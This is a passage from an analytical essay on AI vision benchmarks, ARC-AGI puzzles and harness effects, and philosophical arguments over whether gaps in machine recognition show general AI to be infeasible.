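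The team also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles. The model attempted each puzzle ten times, and the training reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on completing flat patterns nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly improves written reasoning, which doesn't help much with tracing a line. That is plausible, but the training puzzles were also easier for the model than the test, and nobody has shown that a larger model trained on more examples would fail in the same way.

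Their last piece of evidence fits the diagnosis less well. If words are the obstacle, a program that can draw its answer should do better, especially on mazes. Chen's team gave 280 of the puzzles to three image generators and asked them to mark the solution on the picture. The best, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right. All three scored zero on mazes and on connecting tangled lines. The team describe "promising gains" from drawing, particularly on tracking, but the best tracking score was 6.7%. The result doesn't refute the diagnosis, because image generators may fail for other reasons. But it suggests that the models have trouble taking in the picture, as well as expressing what they take in.

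### Working out what a scene implies

In October 2026 two companies published *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test of a different ability. Its 522 questions, on 288 images and 234 silent video clips, have answers that the picture implies but doesn't show. Answering them means working out, for example, whether a car could fit between two parked ones, why a man stopped running after a bus, or what is on a beaker's hidden label if the labels on its neighbours go up in equal steps.

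The researchers rejected any question that a close-up of the picture would answer and any that needed expert knowledge. Three reviewers, one after another, also had to agree on the answer. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and only 522 passed. This filtering favors people over models because it removes questions on which people disagree, but a test needs right answers, and it's hard to see how else to get them for such questions.

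People scored 93.1%. The best of the 25 models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%. Scale Labs, the research arm of one of the two companies, has since added Gemini 4 Argon to its leaderboard at 55.4%. Both this score and GPT-6 Astra's have a margin of error of about four points, so the two models are effectively tied.

Models taking the Humanity's Sixth Sense benchmark had to answer in their own words, and an answer counted only if it met every requirement on a list. A Russian news article, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), was therefore wrong to describe the best model as slightly better than random choice. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% when Guo's team gave it the questions without the pictures.

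The human score comes from 20 annotators. Guo and colleagues report that the annotators were sure of their answers on 459 questions, with 94.1% right, and unsure on 63, with 85.7% right. Those figures correspond to one answer per question, or about 26 per person, and 486 correct answers out of 522. Chance can't explain a gap of 40 points with that many answers, but 20 annotators may not represent people in general. Annotators also wrote the questions, and people with similar backgrounds may find it easier to guess what the writer meant. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem for questions about people's thoughts and feelings, where they treat the scores as agreement with annotators, not as the truth about the people shown.

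Scale AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers, and its partner Elorian is a start-up with its own models. Both benefit commercially if customers believe that today's leading models see badly. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents six sample questions, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got all six wrong on all three attempts.

Some of these failures are convincing. The models answered that the chains on a horse-drawn plough were slack when they were taut, and that a flag was blowing from right to left when the wind was blowing it towards the camera. In another question, the models had to identify the side of the frame from which a traveller with two dogs had entered a painted landscape. They chose the lower-left side, but the official answer is the bottom edge. The difference may be slight, but the marking rules count it as a complete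 failure.

The grading seems reliable. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers, and when Guo's team had two models from other companies regrade a sample, the graders agreed on more than 95% of it. Opus 5 also didn't favour its own answers.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They classed 53% as errors of perception, 41% as failures to infer something the picture doesn't show, and only 5% as faulty reasoning. The Russian article combined the first two categories and attributed 94% of errors to machine vision, but the second includes misjudging what someone intends, which isn't a failure of vision. The perception category is also broad, and includes misjudging whether an object would fit a space or which way something is facing. Mistaking one object, person or social role for another, which is closest to recognition in the ordinary sense, accounts for 20% of the errors. The test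 is therefore strong evidence that models understand scenes less well than people do, but much weaker evidence about recognition.

The models also tended to fail in the same way. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of them did so for the same reason. Image classifiers trained on the same pictures made similar mistakes too. Asking a second model is therefore a poor way to check the first.

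Machines have done better in other comparisons. In "Turing-like" tests first reported in 2022 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, Mengmi Zhang and colleagues asked judges whether answers to vision and language tasks came from a person or a machine. The tasks included describing pictures and listing the objects in them, and the judges often mistook the machines' answers for a person's. This doesn't contradict the puzzle results, because an answer can sound human without being correct. Describing an everyday photograph also depends on what words express well, and Chen's team would expect models to be strong at that.

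### Code and cropping

The largest improvements reported so far on BabyVision have come from letting models use tools. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 68.5% only when it could write and run Python programs, according to the company's page *Kimi K2.6*. That score puts it first on LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard and is well above Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7%. Moonshot AI's page gives scores with and without Python for five models, in percent.

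| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 80.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 38.4 |

With Python, a model can enlarge or measure part of a picture, or write a program that follows a line pixel by pixel. Kimi K2.6 scored only 3.3 points higher than its predecessor without Python but 28 points higher with it, so most of the gain came from better use of the tool rather than better vision. Moonshot ran the rivals' Python tests itself, and some of its staff helped create BabyVision, so an independent check would be useful.

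A score obtained with Python shouldn't count as evidence that the network sees a line as a child does. But it seems unfair to exclude that score when asking whether a machine can solve the puzzle, since the ability to run code is as much a part of a computer as a finger is part of a child tracing a maze. Even with Python, GPT-5.4 scored 14 points below the adults.

Tools were less effective on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Guo and colleagues reran 388 of its questions with models working inside Claude Code or Codex, programs that let a model take many steps, run code and inspect a picture repeatedly. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. The two models tested in Codex gained less, between five and eight points, but one of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest overall at 59.3%.

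A closer look helped most where the evidence was visible in the picture. Across all the tool experiments, wrong answers fell from 944 to 759, and the models missed fewer clues and confused fewer objects. But they made almost as many errors about depth as before, 101 compared with 102. In these errors, the models treat two things that overlap in the picture as if they were next to each other in space. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't show which is further away. People looking at the same picture can usually tell, probably because they know how big things are and how scenes are laid out.

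Looking for longer also has drawbacks. In Claude Code the models generated more than 42,000 tokens of reasoning per question, compared with about 3,000 when they answered directly, and they sometimes replaced a correct first impression with a wrong answer. Similarly, on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of questions about scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only one point higher than GPT-6.1 Sol (60% to 59%), although it used its tools 3.6 times as often.

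More reasoning without tools has mixed effects. In Guo's experiments it generally raised the total score, but when the researchers increased GPT-6 Astra's reasoning by one level, its score on questions about what had happened before the moment pictured fell from 64% to 50%. There were only 50 such questions, so part of that drop may be due to chance. Giving the model more visual input improved results more reliably. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when it received 500 frames from each video instead of 10.

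### Newer models

The remaining possibility is that the gap closes as models improve in general, without anyone working on these puzzles in particular. Guo and colleagues argue that progress of this kind has largely passed intuitive visual reasoning by. Their own results suggest otherwise. They tested several versions of the same models, all with the same questions and without tools, and the later versions mostly did much better:

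| Model line | Scores from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.8, 5, 5.5) | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% |
| GPT Sol (5.6, 6, 6.1) | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% |
| Gemini Flash (3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8) | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% |
| Muse Spark (1.2, 1.3) | 24.5%, 37.4% |

The margins of error are three to four points, so gains of 13 to 21 points are real. The researchers published the questions only after testing these models, so developers probably hadn't trained on them. Developers may still have trained on similar material, so the gains may not reflect general progress. But the gains are hard to reconcile with the view that the gap is fixed.

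Results on BabyVision are less encouraging. The best score without Python in Moonshot AI's table is 51.6%, hardly above the 49.7% that Gemini 3 Pro scored in the original study, although GPT models rose from 34.4% to 49.7% between versions 5.2 and 5.4. Part of any increase could also be due to the questions having been public since January 2026. In June 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI tested newer models on its own image problems. Its article *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many problems that the best models of 2025 had failed to solve, but that their geometric reasoning was still "on par with young children".

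Progress has been faster on a furniture-assembly test run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, where scores rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026. It is unclear from these scores whether the gain came from better visual perception, better planning or more relevant training, but the rise shows how quickly a result on a practical task can go out of date.

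By late 2026 the best models rarely failed at questions chosen for being easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture, leaving out any with steam rising from them. The top five models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a prompt. Much of that fall comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

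Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers that remained across all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with problems in text or symbols. Vision is therefore still the weak point, but scores depend heavily on the test. The same generation of models gets nearly all of Kelly's simple prompts right but only about half of Guo's questions. Both tests use questions chosen partly because models might fail them, so neither score estimates how often a model misreads an ordinary picture.

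## ARC puzzles as a test of novelty

A damaged photograph of a chair may look unlike any image a network was trained on, but the correct answer is still "chair". Someone learning an unfamiliar game faces a different kind of novelty, because the rules are new. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI) to test the ability to handle new rules, and for years machines did badly on it.

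### Why every puzzle has its own rule

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging machines by their skill at particular tasks. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably learn other things too. A chess program's skill is not evidence that it could learn other things, because the skill may come from rules that programmers wrote or from millions of practice games. Chollet argued that developers can use these methods to give a program as much skill as they like.

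He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, over a range of tasks it was not prepared for. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two players with the same background practise several new games for an hour each, the one who then plays better is the more intelligent. Chollet did not claim that this was the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

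A test based on this definition needs tasks that nobody has practised. If all the puzzles followed one rule, a developer could write or train a program for that rule. Each of the 1,000 puzzles in Chollet's collection has its own rule. Most were made by hand, and he kept 200 secret. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. They assume only what some psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people may be born with.

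Each puzzle gives about three examples, each a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver must work out the rule that turns the input into the output, then apply it to a new input and draw the output exactly, including its size. Chollet allowed three tries.

In one ARC puzzle, the rule is to pick the shape that appears most often. A simplified version might start with a black grid containing two blue crosses and one red ring, for which the output is a small grid with one blue cross. The rule could be "copy the blue shape", "copy the cross" or "copy the most common shape". The second input has one blue cross and three green squares, and its output is a green square, which rules out the first two possibilities. The solver then gets a new input with two blue crosses, three red rings and four yellow triangles. The answer is a small grid with one yellow triangle, even though neither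 example contained a triangle or anything yellow.

### Two versions with still grids

In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the secret puzzles. It tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations that its programmers had written. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that programs of this kind led the field for another three years. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% by test-time training, adjusting a network's weights on a puzzle's own examples before the network answers.

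Scores jumped in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the published training puzzles, which Chollet allowed because the secret puzzles had different rules. In 2019 he had written that no existing technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC, and had suggested hand-coding core knowledge into a special programming language. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

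ARC Prize had meanwhile released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It has the same format, but people take about 300 seconds a puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Human test-takers averaged 60%, while o3 scored 3% in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%. In July 2026, 14 months after o3's result, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, far above the human average.

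### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games, use 55 others to test companies' models, and keep the last 55 for competitions.

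The score depends on how many actions a machine needs. For each level it finishes,

level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the machine's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who finished that level. If people need 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A machine that needs fewer actions than people can earn up to 115% on a level, though no game counts for more than 100%. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished ones score nothing.

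The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave 0.37%, under an earlier version of the scoring rule.) Squaring makes slow play look worse than it is, but it can't explain a score this low. ARC Prize stops a machine after five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A model that scores 0.5% must have left at least seven-eighths of the levels, by weight, unfinished.

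ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but it accepted a game if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. The human figure for each level is based only on people who finished it. The newsletter writer Alberto claims in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, though its estimate fits better than Alberto's claim with a standard set only by those who finished.

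Machine scores soon improved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize also published a second score of 99.9% for Astra on the same games.

### What a harness does

To play a game, a language model needs a program around it, called a harness, that sends it each new picture of the game and passes its chosen action back. The harness also determines how much the model can see of earlier moves, and may supply tools or organise its planning, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains.

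Astra's two scores came from harnesses with different kinds of memory. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grows too long.

In July, OpenAI had complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold no more than 42 pictures. The model had to work out the game again at every move, often without access to its beginning. When OpenAI enabled the two settings, GPT-5.6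 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores and costs on the 55 unpublished games, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in $ thousands, Standard | Cost in $ thousands, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
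| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with its own memory features than at any setting without them, and at a lower cost. The 99.9% is the best of six results, but using the best makes little difference because the worst was 96.7%.

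ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to manage with it. Astra's 62.7% on that harness is therefore the right figure for comparing it with other models. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out about coverage by TNW and others.

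The higher figure seems fairer for a comparison with people. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning may hide an ability the model has, which is the kind of mistake Firestone warned about. But ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so outsiders can't check what the model carries from move to move.

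Some harnesses also contain human advice about the games. One that Duke University researchers built raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers harnesses made for the test off limits but accepts general settings open to every customer if ARC Prize reports them clearly. The Provider Adapter is acceptable by this standard.

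ARC Prize also took the Duke result as proof that models could see the games well enough and that their difficulty lay elsewhere. One success with a hand-made strategy is weak evidence for that. *DiG-bench* (2026) treats perception and spatial reasoning as a separate source of difficulty, and rewrites five of the public games as short strings of text to measure how much it matters. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception is the main obstacle. It describes a system that finished 143 of the 183 public levels, typically with about three-quarters as many actions as people. If that is right, part of what looked like an inability to handle new rules was the same perceptual weakness that the tangled lines and block piles exposed.

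Results on public games call for caution because anyone building a harness can study the games first. With the harness in *Tycho* (2026), GPT-5.6 finished all 183 public levels in fewer than half the actions humans took, but the same model family scored only 7.8% on the official test. ARC Prize refuses to count public scores as progress towards general AI.

### Practising for the test

The official games used to test Astra were not public, so OpenAI can't have trained it on them directly unless they leaked. ARC Prize admits a small risk of that, because testing a company's model means sending the games to the company. But a developer can prepare without the actual games by having a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training on the solutions that worked. After enough of this, a puzzle that is officially new may closely resemble several that the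 model has practised.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a line in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for. Its reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. This shows that Gemini's training included ARC material, but not how much it included or how much the model's score depended on it.

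For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the unpublished games unlike the public ones. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check can't detect a resemblance to any games AI developers have invented for training.

Another test suggests that some of the recent gains are narrow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar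 way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, although his test can't show what training data Anthropic used.

The results still have value despite the models' practice, since the human testers had presumably played other games too. Models that had only memorised solutions would fail on games they had never seen, and Astra finished nearly all of them. The claim that programs break down whenever the rules are new is therefore false for games of this type. It is harder to tell how much of this success comes from efficient learning, because Chollet's definition of intelligence counts all relevant experience, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. Two models could get the same score after very different amounts of practice, and by his definition the one that had practised less would be more intelligent.

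### Price and number of tries

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished. That is about $13 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra cost 27 times as much. The difference shrinks if one counts only finished games. For a game that only two in ten people could finish, each human success costs about $69, and Astra's cost is five times that. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost 0.6 cents a session, but that compares energy alone with a commercial price that also covers hardware and staff.

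Extra spending can raise scores considerably. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that makes many attempts with GPT-5.2 and judges which answer is best. It scored 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Without the price, we can therefore infer little from a score about efficiency, which Chollet wanted to measure.

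People no longer need fewer actions than machines, however. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines learned to finish the games. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who earned their bonus for finishing a game and had no reason to save actions. A model can also consider many plans between moves without having them counted as actions.

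ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the games, it had said that a perfect score would not prove general AI. Every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true outside a game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a broader objection, that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. Chollet had listed a similar weakness in 2019, that nobody had shown that a high ARC score predicts success at anything else. He compared his hopes for the test with Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in chess would carry over to other abilities.

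## Whether a gap in recognition can show that general AI is infeasible

Machines now match strangers' faces better than most people, but they still lose a line at a crossing that a child can follow. Suppose that the remaining gap is as large as anyone has claimed and covers every kind of recognition. The conclusion that general AI is infeasible still doesn't follow, because it depends on two claims that people who make the argument rarely state:

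- A general AI would have to recognise things as well as people do.
- No machine will ever recognise things as well as people do.

General AI is infeasible if general intelligence requires human-level recognition and no machine can ever achieve it. But even a permanent gap in recognition would not rule out general AI if a machine could be generally intelligent with poor eyesight. And if some future machine could catch up, today's gap may only mean that the work is unfinished.

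The argument that a gap in recognition shows general AI to be infeasible depends mostly on the claim that no machine will ever match humans at recognition. Test scores can't establish that claim, because they come from particular machines, and anyone who could establish it another way would not need the scores. The best-developed recent arguments for infeasibility are based instead on the mathematics of complex systems, the lack of a body and a culture, the nature of understanding, and the difficulty of learning from examples. Any failures of perception they include are illustrations.

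### Intelligence without sight

Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, where he lectured on subjects including optics. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand, and went on to take a degree and write books. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed educating a machine like a child. He thought the machine's lack of legs or eyes was no great concern, because Keller's example showed that education requires only two-way communication between teacher and pupil.

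These lives show that general intelligence doesn't require vision, though it may still require some form of perception, since Keller had touch, and blind people recognise objects by hand and friends by voice. A general AI might therefore need good recognition through at least one sense, but a poor score on pictures can't show that a machine fails to meet that requirement.

A blind mathematician can't read X-rays, but nobody infers that she lacks general intelligence. One can hold machines to a stricter standard and require general AI to do everything that people's intellects can do, including reading X-rays. By that standard, though, "general AI is infeasible" might mean only that machines will always be bad at a few jobs.

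A machine does not have to recognise things the way people do. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on this point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Networks and people make mistakes on different pictures, but they could still be equally good at recognition.

The argument's other two comparisons concern damage and novelty. A machine that stopped whenever a part failed would be unreliable, but it could still be generally intelligent while it ran. Novelty matters more, because learning new tasks is part of what "general" means. An inability to handle new kinds of problem would therefore rule out general AI, but only if it were permanent.

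### Judging from the machines seen so far

Turing suspected that people believe machines will never do certain things, such as have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream, because they generalise from the machines they have seen. Those machines were ugly, did one narrow job and were useless for a slightly different one. He thought many of these limitations came from the very small storage capacity of machines at the time. He also warned that this kind of generalisation needs a very wide sample. English children, for example, may decide from what they have seen that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

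Past failures still have some value as evidence despite this reply. Inventors tried many different designs for perpetual motion machines over centuries, and their failures were a good reason for doubt even before physicists had a law that explained them. Failures in machine recognition have not been as persistent. Within about a decade of Whitworth and Ryu's complaint about airport programs, the best networks were matching faces as accurately as forensic examiners did.

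Machines' failures at tasks that children find easy also have an explanation that doesn't involve a permanent limit. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection improved the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels effortless because the work is unconscious, so how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how much computing it takes.

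Moravec estimated in 1998 that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as the human retina does. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which suggested about 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Until around 1990, vision programs typically ran on computers that executed about a million instructions a second. If he was even roughly right, those programs had a thousandth of the power needed to match the retina alone, so their failures were weak evidence of what computers can do in general. The whole-brain estimate is crude because it assumes that all brain tissue requires the same amount of computation for its size.

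Moravec's evolutionary account has weaknesses too. The age of an ability is not a reliable measure of its difficulty, and people may remember the tasks that fit the paradox and forget those that are easy for both toddlers and computers, or hard for both. But the account answers Whitworth and Ryu's question about how computers would ever manage what a child learns after five, by suggesting that those things may be easier for a machine. Language models did learn to write working programs and pass professional exams before they could reliably solve the mazes in a children's activity book.

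### Complex systems

A stronger case for infeasibility would apply to every machine, including those not yet built. Landgrebe and Smith claim to make such a case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Smith, a philosopher, says that no machine can achieve general AI, even in principle, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). He and Landgrebe think engineers could not even build a machine as intelligent as a crow.

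Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university, sets out their reasoning in steps, which come down to these:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its mental functions in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system.
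5. So general AI is impossible.

They define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on a long history, not just its last step or two, and which can't be averaged over space or time without losing essential information. Any approximate model of such a system drifts away from it exponentially fast. They count turbulence in a fluid among the simplest examples. They also apply the claim to vision, arguing that scientists understand the path from eye to brain quite well but can't model it precisely enough to replace its damaged parts. They give more weight to language, and consider mastering it both necessary and sufficient for general AI.

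Rapaport mainly objects to the word "cannot". Landgrebe and Smith say they mean it in the mathematical sense, as in the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they give no such proof. They show at most that no known method can model a complex system fully, and then cite leading physicists who thought that no future method would. Smith says that modelling such a system fully would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. That may be so, but earlier mathematicians could hardly have foreseen calculus.

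Rapaport also rejects the claim that emulation is the only way to achieve general AI. An emulation goes through the same steps as the original, while a simulation only has to produce the same kind of result. This distinction greatly weakens the point about exponential drift. A weather program can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but it can generate a realistic day of Paris weather. Similarly, a general AI has to act intelligently, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular person would do next. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but Rapaport points out that human drivers don't have it either.

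Rapaport doesn't show that general AI is possible, because he leaves open how good an imperfect model would have to be. But later developments have favored his view. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could "even begin to collect" enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Companies have since trained language models that can converse on almost any subject, and none of them emulates a brain. These models still make mistakes, and Rapaport denied in 2023 that ChatGPT understood what it was saying. Even so, it has become much harder to believe that emulation is the only route to such abilities.

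### Computers outside the world

In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), the Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland argues that general AI is impossible because computers "are not in the world", an idea he takes from Dreyfus. But he concedes much of what the argument from recognition denies. He calls neural networks "particularly good at pattern recognition" and accepts that they can learn to tell cats from dogs without a list of the differences, as people do.

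Fjelland's most precise argument is about causes. If A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, so no amount of correlated data alone can show which one causes the other. To find out, one has to intervene. In London around 1850, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 households among customers of one water company and 37 per 10,000 among customers of another. The physician John Snow suspected the water, and the epidemic ended after he had a suspect pump sealed. Fjelland argues that computers can't learn about causes because they can't intervene as Snow did.

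That was already doubtful in 2020. A game-playing program can press a key and see what changes, and a robot can do the same by pushing a cup. Bishop, who also argues against general AI, mentions a 2019 DeepMind network that learned by trial and error to solve problems with a causal structure. Fjelland's evidence from conversation is also out of date. He asked Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku called the question dumb but couldn't say why, though Fjelland thought any child could. Mitsuku relied largely on hand-written rules, and current language models can explain what is odd about such a question.

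Fjelland's argument about sharing a human life is harder to answer. He borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients have nightmares and suicidal thoughts and keep getting worse, whatever he tries. The patients are prisoners in Buchenwald, where the psychiatrist has his office. Fjelland argues that knowing where they are explains their condition better than any knowledge of their brain chemistry could, and that people can understand such things because they live in the world too.

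But the missing information is a fact that fits in one sentence, as Roszak showed by stating it for his readers. Fjelland also admits that few of us can put ourselves in the place of a concentration camp prisoner, yet we still understand to some degree. If people can partly understand lives very unlike their own, he needs to explain why a machine that learns about human life from text, video or a robot body could not. He could reply that descriptions only help those who already have a life to compare them with. His argument would then apply to machines without bodies or upbringings, but not to a robot raised among people, which is close to what Turing suggested.

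### Whether programs can understand

Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, describes a toy turtle that researchers had altered so that a network classified it as a rifle from every angle they tested. People still see a turtle, he says, because they understand what turtles are. But his case rests on three arguments that he applies to every possible program, and they would be just as strong if machines recognized objects perfectly.

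Bishop takes his first argument from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of man, book and papers understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Bishop answers that Searle may respond correctly to a joke in Chinese but will never find it funny.

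Another argument, from John Lucas and Roger Penrose, uses the mathematics of Kurt Gödel. Suppose a procedure A contains every sound method that mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. Number all computations that take a single number as input, and write Cₚ(n) for computation p applied to n. A(p, n) stops only if it has established that Cₚ(n) never stops. Now give A the same number twice. A(n, n) is itself a computation on one number, so it must be somewhere on the list, say at position k:

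A(n, n) = Cₖ(n), and therefore A(k, k) = Cₖ(k).

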